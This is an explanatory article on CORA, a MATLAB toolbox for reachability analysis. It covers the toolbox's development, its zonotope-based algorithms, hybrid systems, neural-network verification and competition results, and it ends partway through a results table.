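# CORA, Matthias Althoff's toolbox for reachability analysis

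## What is CORA, how did it develop, and who uses it?

CORA, short for Continuous Reachability Analyzer, is a free toolbox for MATLAB, a commercial programming environment for numerical work. Given a mathematical model of a system, such as a car with its controller or a chemical reactor, CORA computes a set that contains every state the system can reach. Engineers can use that set to prove that the system will never enter a dangerous state. Matthias Althoff began writing CORA in September 2006, according to the version history that the Technical University of Munich (TUM) keeps online. He is now a professor of cyber-physical systems (software-controlled machines and vehicles) at TUM, and his group maintains the toolbox.

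### Why compute sets

Engineers usually check such a system by simulation. They pick a starting state, a value for each parameter, and the inputs and disturbances over time, and a solver computes the resulting trajectory. But nobody knows a car's starting position exactly, the wind can blow with any strength up to some limit, and the car's mass depends on its load. A safety proof has to cover the infinitely many trajectories that are therefore possible, while simulation checks only some of them and can miss one that ends in a collision.

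Reachability analysis does this by calculating with sets of states where a simulation calculates with single states. In the first tool paper on CORA, Althoff (2015), in *An Introduction to CORA 2015*, writes χ(t; x₀, u(·), p) for the state at time t of a system that starts in x₀, receives the inputs u over time and has the parameters p. The exact reachable set at time r is then

$$\mathcal{R}^e(r)=\{\chi(r;x_0,u(\cdot),p)\;|\;x_0\in\mathcal{X}_0,\ \forall t: u(t)\in\mathcal{U}(t),\ p\in\mathcal{P}\}.$$

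The reachable set at time r contains every state the system can be in at that time, given any allowed initial state, any input signal that stays within its bounds and any allowed parameter value. The reachable set over a time interval is the union of these sets for all times in the interval. Proving safety requires the set for the whole interval, because a trajectory can be outside the dangerous region at every time checked and still cross it in between.

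For most classes of system, no algorithm can compute the exact set of reachable states, so CORA computes an over-approximation, a set that contains the exact one and may be larger. To verify safety, the user specifies a set of unsafe states, and CORA computes an over-approximation for the time span of interest. If the two sets do not overlap, the system cannot reach an unsafe state during that time. If they do overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the states in the overlap may or may not be reachable.

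Suppose a reactor's temperature can actually range from 60 to 75 degrees, but CORA returns a range of 55 to 79. If the safety limit is 80 degrees, the proof succeeds. If the limit is 78, the proof fails even though the reactor is still safe. The user can then try to compute a tighter set, which usually takes more computing time, or run simulations to look for a real violation. The result also depends heavily on the algorithm's settings. Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues warn in *Manual v2026* that a poor choice can produce a uselessly large set where a good one would have given a reasonable result. A successful proof holds only for the model, bounds and time span the user entered, so it doesn't cover, for example, a gust stronger than the assumed maximum.

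Many systems are hybrid, meaning that they evolve continuously within a mode and can jump from one mode to another. A bouncing ball, one of the examples in CORA's manual, falls under gravity until it hits the ground, when its velocity reverses. CORA describes a hybrid system as a collection of modes (called "locations" in the code). Each mode has its own equations of motion, one or more transitions, and an invariant, which is the set of states in which the system may stay in that mode. Each transition has a guard set, the states in which the jump may happen.

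### The design of the 2015 version

Althoff built CORA so that people who develop reachability algorithms could quickly put together their own computations. Most of its design follows from that aim.

Althoff chose MATLAB because it runs scripts without a compilation step. Developers can stop the program at any line and inspect its variables, which makes algorithms easier to understand and debug. The choice favored researchers' convenience over speed, since interpreted code tends to run more slowly than compiled code.

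The toolbox is object-oriented. Each type of set and each type of system is a class that hides its data and internal workings from the user, so developers can improve one class without redesigning the rest. Althoff also made MATLAB's arithmetic operators work on sets. If M is a matrix and Z a set, `M*Z` returns the set of all Mx with x in Z. `Z1+Z2` returns the Minkowski sum, which contains every sum of a point from the first set and a point from the second. For a system whose next state is Ax + u, where x can lie anywhere in the set X and u anywhere in U, the next reachable set is written AX ⊕ U in a research paper and `A*X+U` in CORA. Althoff chose this notation because a formula that looks almost the same in the code and in the paper leaves less room for programming errors.

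The last choice is how to store a set, for example as an interval, a polytope or a zonotope. Most of the set classes offer methods with the same names, so users can switch representations without changing the line `A*X+U`. But the result depends on the representation. An interval can only store an upright box, so it cannot store the tilted box that a rotation produces. In such cases CORA returns an over-approximation, here a larger upright box. Some classes also lack operations that others have, and capsules (cylinders with rounded ends) support only two of the seven basic operations that Althoff and colleagues tabulate in the current manual.

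Althoff applied a similar idea to systems, although some classes cover everything that others do. The class for differential-algebraic systems, for instance, includes ordinary nonlinear systems as a special case. He kept the narrower classes because they allow much faster algorithms. The 2015 version had seven classes for sets, and the class diagram in the v2026 manual has seventeen.

### Releases from 2012 to v2026

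CORA was already nine years old when the 2015 paper introduced it. Althoff received his doctorate from TUM in 2010 with a dissertation on reachability analysis and the safety of autonomous cars. According to his TUM profile, he then worked at Carnegie Mellon University until 2012 and at Ilmenau until 2013, when he returned to Munich as a professor. An archived TUM download page lists CORA 2012 alongside the 2015 and 2016 versions. The basic algorithm for nonlinear systems dates back to a 2008 conference paper by Althoff, Olaf Stursberg and Martin Buss. The toolbox still contains a module that predicts the movements of other road vehicles, a subject close to that of the dissertation.

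In 2015 Althoff listed as one of CORA's strengths that it worked with two established MATLAB toolboxes, INTLAB for interval arithmetic and MPT for polytopes. Both connections later caused problems. INTLAB stopped being free, and for the 2016 version Althoff and Grebenyuk wrote their own replacement, which they tested against INTLAB and described in *Implementation of Interval Arithmetic in CORA 2016* (2017). They wrote that it was the only free implementation of interval arithmetic that ran on the versions of MATLAB current at the time. Interval arithmetic takes a range for each variable and returns a range that is sure to contain the result of a formula. The returned range can be too wide because the method treats every occurrence of a variable as a separate quantity. For x between 0 and 1, for example, it places x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0.

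Version 2018 added Taylor models, which enclose a function in a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error. It also let CORA read the model files of SpaceEx, another verification tool for hybrid systems, according to TUMcps' *A Tool for COntinuous Reachability Analysis*, the front page of the code repository. Althoff and colleagues call the SpaceEx format the quasi-standard for exchanging models between tools of this kind, so the import gave CORA's users a stock of ready-made models and a graphical editor for building new ones. In a joint EU project, part of CORA became CORA/SX, a C++ extension of SpaceEx with the zonotope class and the 2008 algorithm for nonlinear systems.

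TUM aimed the 2021 release at a wider range of users. It added a graphical interface for people who cannot program in MATLAB, and an algorithm for nonlinear systems that chooses its own settings to avoid badly tuned computations. It also added set-based observers, which use measurements from a running system to compute a set guaranteed to contain the system's state. In 2015 the toolbox computed only over-approximations, but since 2021 it has also offered inner-approximations, which contain only states the system can reach. If an inner-approximation overlaps the unsafe states, CORA has proved the system unsafe, whereas the same overlap with an over-approximation would be inconclusive.

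Later versions are numbered for the year after their release. TUM's *CORA v2024* (2023), released on 23 October 2023, replaced MPT with the group's own polytope class. It also added functions for checking models against measurements, an import for neural networks in the common ONNX format, and a command, `verify`, that checks a specification automatically, mainly for linear systems. TUM's *CORA v2025* (2024), released on 21 October 2024, added further inner-approximations, algorithms that compute backwards in time, and spectrahedral shadows, a set representation that can express every convex set type in the toolbox. The developers also reworked all the classes for dynamic systems, partly to ensure they were correct.

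TUM's *CORA v2026* (2025), released on 14 October 2025, can identify a suitable model from data and extends the work on neural networks. It also changes `contains`, the command that tests whether one set lies inside another. Previously, "false" could mean either that part of the set lay outside or that CORA could not determine the answer. The command now also returns a certificate that distinguishes the two cases. By February 2026, TUMcps' *Releases* had reached v2026.0.1. If the group kept to its usual schedule, v2027 was due in October 2026, but no announcement has surfaced, so v2026 is the last version that can be confirmed.

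### Developers, licence and cost

Althoff started CORA alone, but it has long been a group project. He wrote the current manual with Niklas Kochdumper, Tobias Ladner, Maximilian Perschl and Mark Wetzlinger. The manual lists how many files in each module fourteen people have worked on. Across all modules, the totals are 1,374 files for Wetzlinger, 872 for Althoff, 825 for Ladner and 713 for Kochdumper. These numbers are crude, because a one-line correction counts as much as a new algorithm and several people can share a file, but they do show how the work is divided. Althoff has the most files in the module for continuous systems and none in the one for neural networks, where Ladner has 98 and Lukas Koller 52. Another 39 people receive thanks for individual contributions.

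Nearly half of Wetzlinger's files are unit tests, small programs that check whether a function returns what it should. These tests matter a great deal in a verification tool because its mathematical guarantees hold only if the code is correct. Version 2025.1.1, for example, fixed an error in the analysis of discrete-time linear systems, where CORA had computed the last output set from the previous step's input. When the input varies, such a set can miss outputs that the system produces, so a proof that relies on it is invalid. Althoff and colleagues state that they do not guarantee bug-free code. They also report that numerical results may vary with the MATLAB version, and that they tested v2026 with R2024b.

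CORA is available under the GNU General Public License, version 3. Anyone may use, change and pass on the code, but whoever distributes a modified version must do so under the same licence. The toolbox is free, but it runs on paid software, namely MATLAB with the Symbolic Math Toolbox, the Optimization Toolbox and the Statistics and Machine Learning Toolbox. The neural-network functions also require the Deep Learning Toolbox with its ONNX converter, and the Parallel Computing Toolbox for computing on graphics processors. CORA also needs YALMIP, a third-party optimisation package. Even the Docker package that the group supplies for reproducing results has a place for the user's MATLAB licence file. The group has got round this for some of its competition results by publishing them on Code Ocean, a web service where readers can rerun the computations without installing anything.

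### Evidence of use

The number of people who run CORA is hard to establish, because citations and GitHub statistics don't measure use directly. Citations of the 2015 paper include papers that only mention CORA as related work. They can also miss users who cite only the manual, which TUM's *Publications* page gives as a reference alongside the paper. On GitHub, the site that hosts the code, people can star CORA to bookmark it or fork it to copy the code, but they may never run it.

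Downloads from File Exchange, the MathWorks site for user-contributed programs, would measure actual use more closely, but most downloads probably happen elsewhere. TUM advises users to copy the repository from GitHub and update it regularly. The File Exchange entry, Althoff's *CORA* (2025), skips from the 2021 release to version 2025.1.0, and in May 2026 its latest version was still 2025.1.1, months after v2026 had appeared on GitHub.

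In April 2026, the CORA entry in the MaRDI portal, a German catalogue of mathematical research data, listed 87 items under "Cited In". Only about a quarter of them are papers. The rest are other programs, including the Ellipsoidal Toolbox, whose technical report dates from 2006, the year Althoff began writing CORA. So a program's presence on the list is unlikely to mean that it runs CORA, or even that its makers cited CORA.

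The papers are also mixed. At least three have Althoff as an author: a comparison of state estimators, a study of how hard it is to decide whether one zonotope contains another, and a paper on testing models against measurements. One of the others presents HyPro, another tool for hybrid systems, and may well cite CORA only for comparison. Another designs a steering controller for autonomous vehicles using zonotopes. Someone might use CORA for that task, but it is unclear from the title whether anyone did. The 87 items are evidence that the field knows CORA, but they are almost useless for counting the outside groups that run it.

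Software built on CORA is stronger evidence of use, but it too is connected to Munich. Althoff's group developed AROC, a toolbox that constructs controllers and proves that they reach a target and avoid obstacles. CORA/SX brought CORA's code into a tool developed elsewhere, but through a project that linked the two development teams.

TUM's *Software* page presents the group's programs as tools for academic and industrial use but doesn't name a company. There is no known published account of a firm using CORA to verify a product, though this is weak evidence that none has, since companies have little reason to describe how they check their designs. Still, the developers' disclaimer suggests that CORA is used mainly in research. In it, Althoff and colleagues call CORA a prototype, "primarily for research", and say that users need expert knowledge to get the best results.

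## How does CORA compute all the states a system can reach?

CORA divides the time span into short steps. In each step, it starts from the set of states the system may be in, computes the set it may be in at the end of the step, and encloses all the states it may pass through in between. A run can take hundreds of steps, so each set operation has to be fast and add very little excess to the set, because later steps carry any excess forward.

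### Zonotopes and other ways to store a set

CORA stores most of these sets as zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g⁽¹⁾, …, g⁽ᵖ⁾, called generators. It contains every point that one can reach from the centre by adding all the generators, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1:

$$\mathcal{Z}=\Big\{c+\sum_{i=1}^{p}\beta_i\,g^{(i)}\;\Big|\;\beta_i\in[-1,1]\Big\}.$$

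In two dimensions, one generator gives a line segment, two usually give a parallelogram, and three usually give a hexagon. The zonotope order is p/n, the number of generators divided by the number of dimensions, and measures how detailed the zonotope is.

A zonotope's description stays short in high dimensions. One with 50 generators in ten dimensions takes 510 numbers to store. It can have more than two billion faces, according to the formula in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper and Althoff, 2019), and storing it as a list of inequalities would require one per face.

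To multiply a zonotope by a matrix M, CORA multiplies the centre and every generator by M. One example in the manual has its centre at (0, 0) and the generators (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The matrix

$$M=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\-1&0.5\end{bmatrix}$$

turns the generators into (1, −0.5), (1, −1) and (0, 0.5) and leaves the centre in place. The result is exact. Every point of the old zonotope is a sum of generators with certain factors, and M sends it to the sum of the new generators with the same factors.

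The Minkowski sum of two zonotopes is exact too. CORA adds the two centres and joins the two lists of generators. This takes almost no computing time, but the list gets longer with every sum.

Other operations lead outside the class of zonotopes. Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, while a square with one corner cut off is not, so the intersection of two zonotopes is generally not a zonotope. The same goes for unions, for convex hulls (the smallest convex set around two sets) and for quadratic maps, which can bend a set. CORA then returns a larger zonotope that contains the true result, or the user can switch to another representation. Althoff and colleagues list which operations are exact for which representation. Here is a selection:

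| Representation | Linear map | Minkowski sum | Convex hull | Quadratic map | Intersection | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | larger | exact | larger | larger | exact | larger |
| Zonotope | exact | exact | larger | larger | larger | larger |
| Constrained zonotope | exact | exact | exact | larger | exact | larger |
| Polynomial zonotope | exact | exact | exact* | exact* | – | – |
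| Constrained polynomial zonotope | exact | exact | exact* | exact* | exact* | exact* |

The asterisk means the result is exact only if the set has no independent generators, a term used for polynomial zonotopes, which are discussed below. A dash means the manual has no entry.

A constrained zonotope is a zonotope whose factors must also satisfy a system of linear equations, and it can describe any bounded polytope. CORA also has zonotope bundles. A bundle represents the intersection of several zonotopes by listing them, so CORA never has to compute the intersection. As a result, adding a zonotope to a bundle gives too large a set, as Althoff shows in his 2018 tutorial *Build Your Own Reachability Analyzer with CORA*, although the current manual lists the operation as exact.

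A safety proof also requires testing whether the reachable set overlaps the unsafe set. CORA can test a zonotope against an interval or a polytope exactly, but it has only approximate tests for constrained polynomial zonotopes. Constrained polynomial zonotopes are therefore not always the best choice, even though they compare best in the table.

### One time step of a linear system

In a linear system, the state x changes according to ẋ = Ax + u. The matrix A describes how x changes without input, and the input u, which includes disturbances, can take any value in a set U at any moment. Althoff derives the computation for one time step of length r.

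Without any input, a system that starts in x(0) is in the state e^{Ar}x(0) at time r, where

$$e^{Ar}=I+Ar+\frac{(Ar)^2}{2!}+\frac{(Ar)^3}{3!}+\dots$$

is the matrix exponential. One matrix multiplication therefore moves the whole initial set, and zonotopes allow that exactly. The series never ends, so CORA adds the terms up to some power l and bounds the rest. Each remaining term is at most ω = ‖A‖r/(l+2) times the size of the one before it, where ‖A‖ is a measure of the size of A. If ω is below 1, a geometric series shows that no entry of the matrix is off by more than

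$$\frac{(\|A\|r)^{l+1}}{(l+1)!}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\omega}.$$

For the tutorial's five-dimensional example, with r = 0.04 and l = 4, this bound is below 0.000003.

Because the system is linear, CORA can compute the effect of the inputs separately, as if the system had started at zero, and add it to the set reached without inputs using a Minkowski sum. The main part of this effect is the set rU. For example, if the time step r is 0.04 seconds, a disturbance that accelerates a car by at most 1 m/s² can change its speed by at most 0.04 m/s. Further terms of the form Aⁱrⁱ⁺¹U/(i+1)! account for how the system responds to those changes during the rest of the step.

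To cover the motion between the start and end of a time step, CORA first treats each trajectory as a straight line between its endpoints. These lines all lie in the convex hull of the initial set and the mapped set. Real trajectories curve, so CORA enlarges the hull by a bound on how far they can deviate from these lines. The leading term of the bound is A²r²/8 times the initial state, so halving the time step r cuts the enlargement to about a quarter.

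### Order reduction

Every Minkowski sum adds generators to the zonotope. In a discrete-time example from the same tutorial, the set starts with five generators and gains five per step, so it would have 630 after 125 steps. CORA limits the number of generators through order reduction, which replaces the zonotope with a somewhat larger one that has fewer generators.

The default reduction method, Girard's, keeps some of the generators and encloses the others in an axis-aligned box. For example, the zonotope with generators (1, −0.5), (1, −1) and (0, 0.5) has an area of 6. If only two generators are allowed, Girard's method boxes all three and returns the square from −2 to 2 in both directions, which has an area of 16. Scott's method drops one generator and stretches the other two so that the result still contains the original zonotope. It stretches (1, −0.5) and (1, −1) to (2, −1) and (2,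 −2), which gives a parallelogram with an area of 8.

Boxing adds the most error in systems that rotate. Suppose a square turns by 45 degrees per step. The upright box around the turned square is √2 times as wide as the square, so if CORA boxes the set at every step, the set is 16 times too wide after one full turn, when the true square is back where it started. This growth is called the wrapping effect. Stretching works badly when the two remaining generators are almost parallel, because it takes very large multiples of them to cover a vector roughly perpendicular to them.

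A run normally uses one reduction method throughout. In *RAZeR*, Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026) choose between boxing and stretching for each surplus generator by estimating which will enlarge the set less after the next step's matrix is applied. They ran CORA v2026.1.0 on eleven nonlinear test scenarios with maximum orders from 3 to 20. In almost all of them, the final set was tighter than with the best of four fixed methods, for about 10% more computing time on average. Some runs with a fixed method failed because the set exploded in size. The new method did worse on the ROBE and JET benchmarks, which they attribute to poor predictions of the next matrix.

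### Nonlinear systems

In a nonlinear system, ẋ = f(x, u), no single matrix maps the whole set correctly, so CORA's basic method is conservative linearisation. In each step, it replaces f with a linear model and computes a set L that contains every possible error in that model. It then treats the error as one more unknown input and reuses the algorithm for linear systems. The result still contains every reachable state because the true f always lies within the linear model plus L.

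The size of L depends on the width of the set. For f(x) = x², the linear model around x = 1 is 2x − 1, and its error is (x − 1)². The error is at most 0.01 if the set extends 0.1 to either side of 1, and at most 0.25 if it extends 0.5, so a set five times as wide has a maximum error 25 times as large.

CORA needs the error to compute the reachable set, but the error itself depends on that set. CORA therefore starts with a guess for the error, uses it to compute the reachable set, and then bounds the actual error over that set. If the bound lies inside the guess, the guess was large enough, and CORA repeats the computation with the smaller bound to get a tighter set. Otherwise it enlarges the guess and tries again. After several failures, it splits the set and follows each part separately. Narrower parts have smaller errors, but the number of parts can grow quickly, so CORA can also discard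 parts that others already cover.

For strongly nonlinear systems, Althoff and colleagues recommend conservative polynomialisation. It keeps the quadratic and possibly higher-order terms of f in the model, which usually leaves a much smaller error and lets CORA handle wider sets without splitting them. For f(x) = x², the error is zero. But CORA must then apply a quadratic map to the set, and zonotopes, as Althoff wrote in 2015, "are not particularly good at over-approximating" the results. He had introduced polynomial zonotopes in 2013 for this reason.

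### Polynomial zonotopes

In a polynomial zonotope the factors may be multiplied together or raised to powers, so the set can be curved and non-convex. CORA uses the definition

$$\mathcal{PZ}=\Big\{c+\sum_{i=1}^{h}\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{m}\alpha_k^{E_{(k,i)}}\Big)G_{(\cdot,i)}+\sum_{j=1}^{q}\beta_j\,G_{I(\cdot,j)}\;\Big|\;\alpha_k,\beta_j\in[-1,1]\Big\}.$$

The columns of G and G_I are the generators, and the matrix E lists the power of each factor in each term. The α are called dependent factors because the same α can appear in several terms. The β are independent factors, and each appears in only one term, as in an ordinary zonotope. CORA's computations with the dependent part are exact but slow, while those with the independent part are fast but often enlarge the set.

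The 2013 version had no matrix E and stored a generator for every possible product of factors up to a chosen degree, even if most of these generators were zero. With 20 factors and a degree of ten, that is 30,045,015 generators. Kochdumper and Althoff's sparse form stores only the products that occur, so a set with only one such product needs only one generator. It also doesn't require fixing the highest degree in advance.

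A small example shows what the extra terms achieve. The points (b, b²) with b between −1 and 1 form a piece of a parabola. Suppose a safety rule requires x₁ − x₂ to stay below 0.5. On this curve, x₁ − x₂ equals b − b², whose true maximum is 0.25, at b = 0.5, so the rule holds.

When CORA converts this curve to a zonotope, it replaces b² with a new factor that ranges from 0 to 1 independently of b. The result is the box [−1, 1] × [0, 1]. The box contains the point (1, 0), where x₁ − x₂ is 1, so the proof fails.

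A polynomial zonotope stores the curve exactly, with one factor α = b, the generator (1, 0) for α and the generator (0, 1) for α². This isn't enough for the proof, because CORA still has to find the largest value of α − α². If it bounds the terms separately, α is at most 1 and α² is at least 0, so the upper bound is again 1.

Splitting b at 0 solves the problem. Each half gets a new factor s that runs from −1 to 1 around the middle of that half:

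$$b=0.5+0.5s:\quad b-b^2=0.25-0.25s^2,$$
$$b=-0.5+0.5s:\quad b-b^2=-0.75+s-0.25s^2.$$

Bounding the terms separately now gives a maximum of 0.25 for each half, so the proof succeeds. Kochdumper and Althoff note that how tight such a bound is depends only on the method used to bound the polynomial. Slower methods than term-by-term arithmetic, such as Bernstein polynomials or verified global optimisation, can give tighter bounds.

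Shared factors help with sums too. A Minkowski sum treats its two sets as unrelated, just as interval arithmetic does with repeated variables. In a nonlinear time step, the linear and quadratic parts of the result depend on the same starting state, so CORA adds them factor by factor to preserve this connection. But order reduction gradually moves more of the set into the independent part, where the connection is lost. CORA can turn independent generators back into dependent ones, but in v2026 it does so only if the user sets a threshold.

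Polynomialisation can be inaccurate for wide sets because CORA takes its polynomials from Taylor series, which are accurate near one point and for many functions diverge beyond a certain distance from it. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, give the example of 1/(1 + 25x²) for x between −1 and 1. The Taylor series around 0 converges only for x between −0.2 and 0.2. A Taylor enclosure of degree ten is about 30 million times too wide, and a higher degree makes it worse. Xie and Alanwar keep the polynomial zonotopes but use Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the whole interval at once, and get an enclosure 1.3 times the true size. The advantage depends on the model. In 280 paired runs on systems with purely polynomial equations, the two methods gave identical results.

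### Jumps between modes

In a hybrid system, CORA computes the reachable set within one mode as it would for any continuous system, until the set meets a guard set. The transition to the next mode is difficult to handle because the states in the set don't all reach the guard set at the same time. In the tutorial's bouncing-ball example, the ball starts at a height between 0.95 and 1.05 with a velocity between −0.05 and 0.05, and gravity is set to 1. The ball can hit the ground at any time from about 1.33 to 1.50. With a time step of 0.05, several consecutive sets overlap the guard set.

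CORA intersects each of these sets with the guard set and usually encloses all the pieces in one box. It then applies the jump to the box, here by multiplying the velocity by −0.75, and continues in the new mode. Using one box keeps the number of pieces from multiplying with each bounce, but the box also contains states that the ball cannot reach, and a badly oriented box contains many of them. CORA can align the box with the coordinate axes, with the main directions in which the pieces spread, or with the direction of motion. It can also compute several boxes and keep only their intersection.

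Users can choose among seven methods for computing the intersection. One converts the sets to polytopes, which can be intersected exactly, but this is slow in high dimensions. Another uses constrained zonotopes. A method called "pancake" slows the model down as it approaches the guard set, so that the reachable set becomes very flat and can often cross in a single time step. For curved guard sets, CORA encloses the intersection in polynomial zonotopes.

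A system with many components can have far too many combined modes to list. Fifteen components with ten modes each, for example, have 10¹⁵ combined modes. CORA therefore builds a combined mode only when the reachable set enters it. In v2026 this works only if the components are linear within each mode.

### Choosing the settings

To run CORA with a standard algorithm, the user has to choose at least the algorithm, the time step, the number of terms in the matrix exponential and the maximum zonotope order. Nonlinear systems need more settings. The tutorial's quadrotor example, which has twelve state variables, uses a time step of 0.1 seconds, four terms and a maximum order of 50. It also limits the order to 5 for intermediate results and to 1 for the set from which CORA computes the linearisation error, and it sets a limit on that error beyond which CORA splits the set.

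A long time step makes trajectories curve more and lets the set spread further from the point of linearisation. A short one requires more steps, and each extra order reduction can enlarge the computed set. A high zonotope order keeps the set tight but slows down every operation. In a nonlinear system, poor settings can make errors compound. A wide set has a large linearisation error, which makes the next set wider still, and after a few steps the set can be too large for us to prove anything about the system.

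In the tutorial, Althoff described automatic tuning as future work, but he and his colleagues now recommend the adaptive algorithm for all linear systems. The user sets only an upper limit on the error from over-approximation, and CORA picks the time step, the number of terms and the zonotope order to stay within that limit. By default, the limit is one hundredth of the longest edge of the box around the initial set.

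*Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues, 2022) extends this to the whole proof. If the over-approximation and the inner-approximation don't settle whether the system is safe, the algorithm can tighten the error limit and try again, so the user doesn't have to guess how precise the approximations must be.

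For nonlinear systems, CORA has adaptive versions of both linearisation and polynomialisation, and the user only has to choose between the two. Krsmanović and colleagues write that such algorithms weigh the excess they add now against the excess it will cause in later steps, and that earlier algorithms did not choose the reduction method. Hybrid systems still need more manual work because the user has to decide how CORA intersects the set with the guard sets and, for several intersection methods, how it orients the boxes.

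## How does CORA verify neural networks and fit models to measured data?

The computations described so far start from equations that an engineer has written down. CORA also has functions for systems controlled by a trained neural network, whose behavior is hard to predict from its thousands of weights, and for systems whose equations are only an estimate fitted to measurements.

### Passing a set through a network

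CORA mainly handles feed-forward networks, in which data passes through a sequence of layers. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector. An activation layer then applies the same function to every entry of the result. A common choice is ReLU, max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. CORA also supports the S-shaped functions sigmoid and tanh.

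In open-loop verification, which checks the network alone, the user specifies a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs. For an image classifier, the inputs could be all images that differ only slightly from a photo of a stop sign, and the unsafe outputs would be those in which another class gets the highest score. Closed-loop verification checks a system that the network controls over time.

A linear layer maps a zonotope exactly, as a matrix does in a linear system. ReLU bends the set wherever an entry can be either positive or negative. Following the two cases separately for 50 such entries can produce 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁵, so CORA encloses the function instead.

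Suppose x lies between −1 and 2. On this range, ReLU never falls below the line (2/3)x and never rises above (2/3)x + 2/3, so

$$y=\tfrac{2}{3}x+\tfrac{1}{3}\pm\tfrac{1}{3}$$

contains every true output. As a zonotope, the input is x = 0.5 + 1.5β₁, and the enclosure becomes y = 2/3 + β₁ + β₂/3, where the new factor β₂ covers the gap between the two lines. The enclosure runs from −2/3 to 2, although ReLU never returns a negative number. If x could only be positive or only negative, ReLU would be a straight line and the result would be exact.

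The factor β₁ appears in both x and y, so the zonotope preserves the dependence between them. If a later layer computes y − x, the true result lies between 0 and 1. The zonotope gives a range of −2/3 to 1, while interval arithmetic, which keeps only the separate ranges of x and y, gives −2 to 3.

Kochdumper, Christian Schilling, Althoff and Stanley Bak tightened the enclosure in 2023 by replacing the straight line with a polynomial, which polynomial zonotopes can evaluate. For the same ReLU, a well-chosen quadratic gives

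$$y=\tfrac{1}{4}x^2+\tfrac{1}{2}x+\tfrac{1}{8}\pm\tfrac{1}{8},$$

which cuts the error margin from 1/3 to 1/8. The price is a growing number of generators, because each layer multiplies factors together, so CORA again needs order reduction. In a second paper from 2023, Ladner and Althoff used sensitivity analysis to refine the approximations automatically.

### Settling undecided cases

If the enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, the network may still be safe. CORA's `verify` function for networks then tests single inputs, such as the centre of the input set, for a counterexample. It can also split the input set, or split a ReLU at zero so that the ReLU is a straight line on each side, and treat each part as a new, smaller problem. `verify` returns "true" if it proves the network safe, "false" with a counterexample if it finds one, and an empty result if it does neither.

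Splitting alone can create a huge number of parts. Koller, Ladner and Althoff reduce that number by using the specification to discard inputs that are already known to be safe. In the ReLU example, suppose that outputs of −0.5 or less are unsafe. The first enclosure reaches −2/3, so it does not prove safety. But y = 2/3 + β₁ + β₂/3 can only be −0.5 or less if β₁ is at most −5/6, and therefore x is at most −0.75, so every other input is safe. For x between −1 and −0.75, ReLU is exactly zero, so a second enclosure of only these inputs completes the proof. This method needs only matrix operations on zonotopes, and CORA can run it for many parts at once on a graphics processor.

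Version 2026 also uses verification to explain a network's predictions. A sufficient explanation is a selection of inputs, such as certain pixels, whose values guarantee the prediction under any allowed change to the other inputs. To test a selection, one can fix its inputs, let the rest vary within the allowed range and verify the network for the resulting set. The same release added verification of graph neural networks, which take in a set of connected points, such as the stations of a power grid, and combine the data at each point with data from its neighbours.

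### Networks that control machines

When a neural network controls a machine, its output changes the machine's state, and the new state becomes the network's next input. CORA therefore alternates between enclosing the network's outputs for the current set of states and computing the states the machine can reach before the controller next reads its sensors. Each new set of states is then used as the network's input.

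The control signal depends on the state. If CORA treats them as independent, the computed reachable set is far too large, just as interval arithmetic overestimates x − x by treating the two x's as independent. Polynomial zonotopes avoid much of this error by using the same factors to represent the state and the control signal.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a typical test from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition between reachability tools. A network with five layers of 20 neurons each controls the acceleration of a car that follows another. The car in front suddenly slows down. The gap between them starts at 79 to 100 metres. For the next five seconds, it must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed, which comes to about 52 metres at the start. The controller acts every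 0.1 seconds, so CORA has to pass a set through the network about 50 times, and any overestimate of the set carries over from one cycle to the next.

For most of these benchmarks, CORA starts with random simulations. If one violates the specification, CORA recomputes that run with reachability analysis, because numerical errors in the simulation could produce a false alarm. If none does, CORA tries to prove that the specification holds.

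### Training networks that are easier to verify

Small changes in the input cause large changes in the output of some networks, and such networks are hard to verify with any method. In a 2025 paper, Koller, Ladner and Althoff addressed this during training. Ordinary training passes an example through the network, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Set-based training surrounds the example with a zonotope of slightly altered inputs, passes the whole zonotope through the network and minimises

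$$E_{\text{set}}=(1-\tau)\,E_{\text{point}}+\tau\,E_{\text{volume}}.$$

The first term is the usual error, and the second grows with the size of the output set. The user chooses τ between 0, where only the error counts, and 1, where only the size of the output set counts. At τ = 1, even a network that returned the same output for every input would score perfectly.

CORA offers the same approach for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error. One network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, estimates how good they are. The user can train either both networks or only the actor with sets.

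The CORA team also contributed a benchmark named "cora" to the yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). It consists of image classifiers with the same architecture, each trained with one of three methods: ordinary training, set-based training, or interval bound propagation, which uses boxes in place of zonotopes. The time limits are short to reward fast verification. In 2025, the tool CORA solved 143 of the benchmark's 180 problems, while the competition's winner solved 153. These totals combine all three kinds of training, so they don't show whether set-based training made the networks easier to verify.

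### Results in VNN-COMP

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered the competition and seven finished. There were 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones; the extended benchmarks were those that fewer than half of the participants had voted for. The organisers ran every tool on rented computers of equal cost. A tool received 10 points for each proof or valid counterexample, nothing for an undecided problem and −150 for a wrong answer. The tool with the most points on each benchmark then scored 100 and the others scored in proportion to their points, so the maximum for the regular benchmarks was 1,600.

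CORA came fourth with 987.2. The winner, α,β-CROWN, scored 1,566.9, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. CORA received full marks on five benchmarks and almost none on some others, as this selection shows:

| Benchmark | Subject | Problems | CORA's proofs | CORA's counterexamples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sat-relu | Logic formulas written as networks | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
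| acasxu | Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 137 | 46 | 98.4 |
| cora | Image classification | 180 | 19 | 124 | 93.5 |
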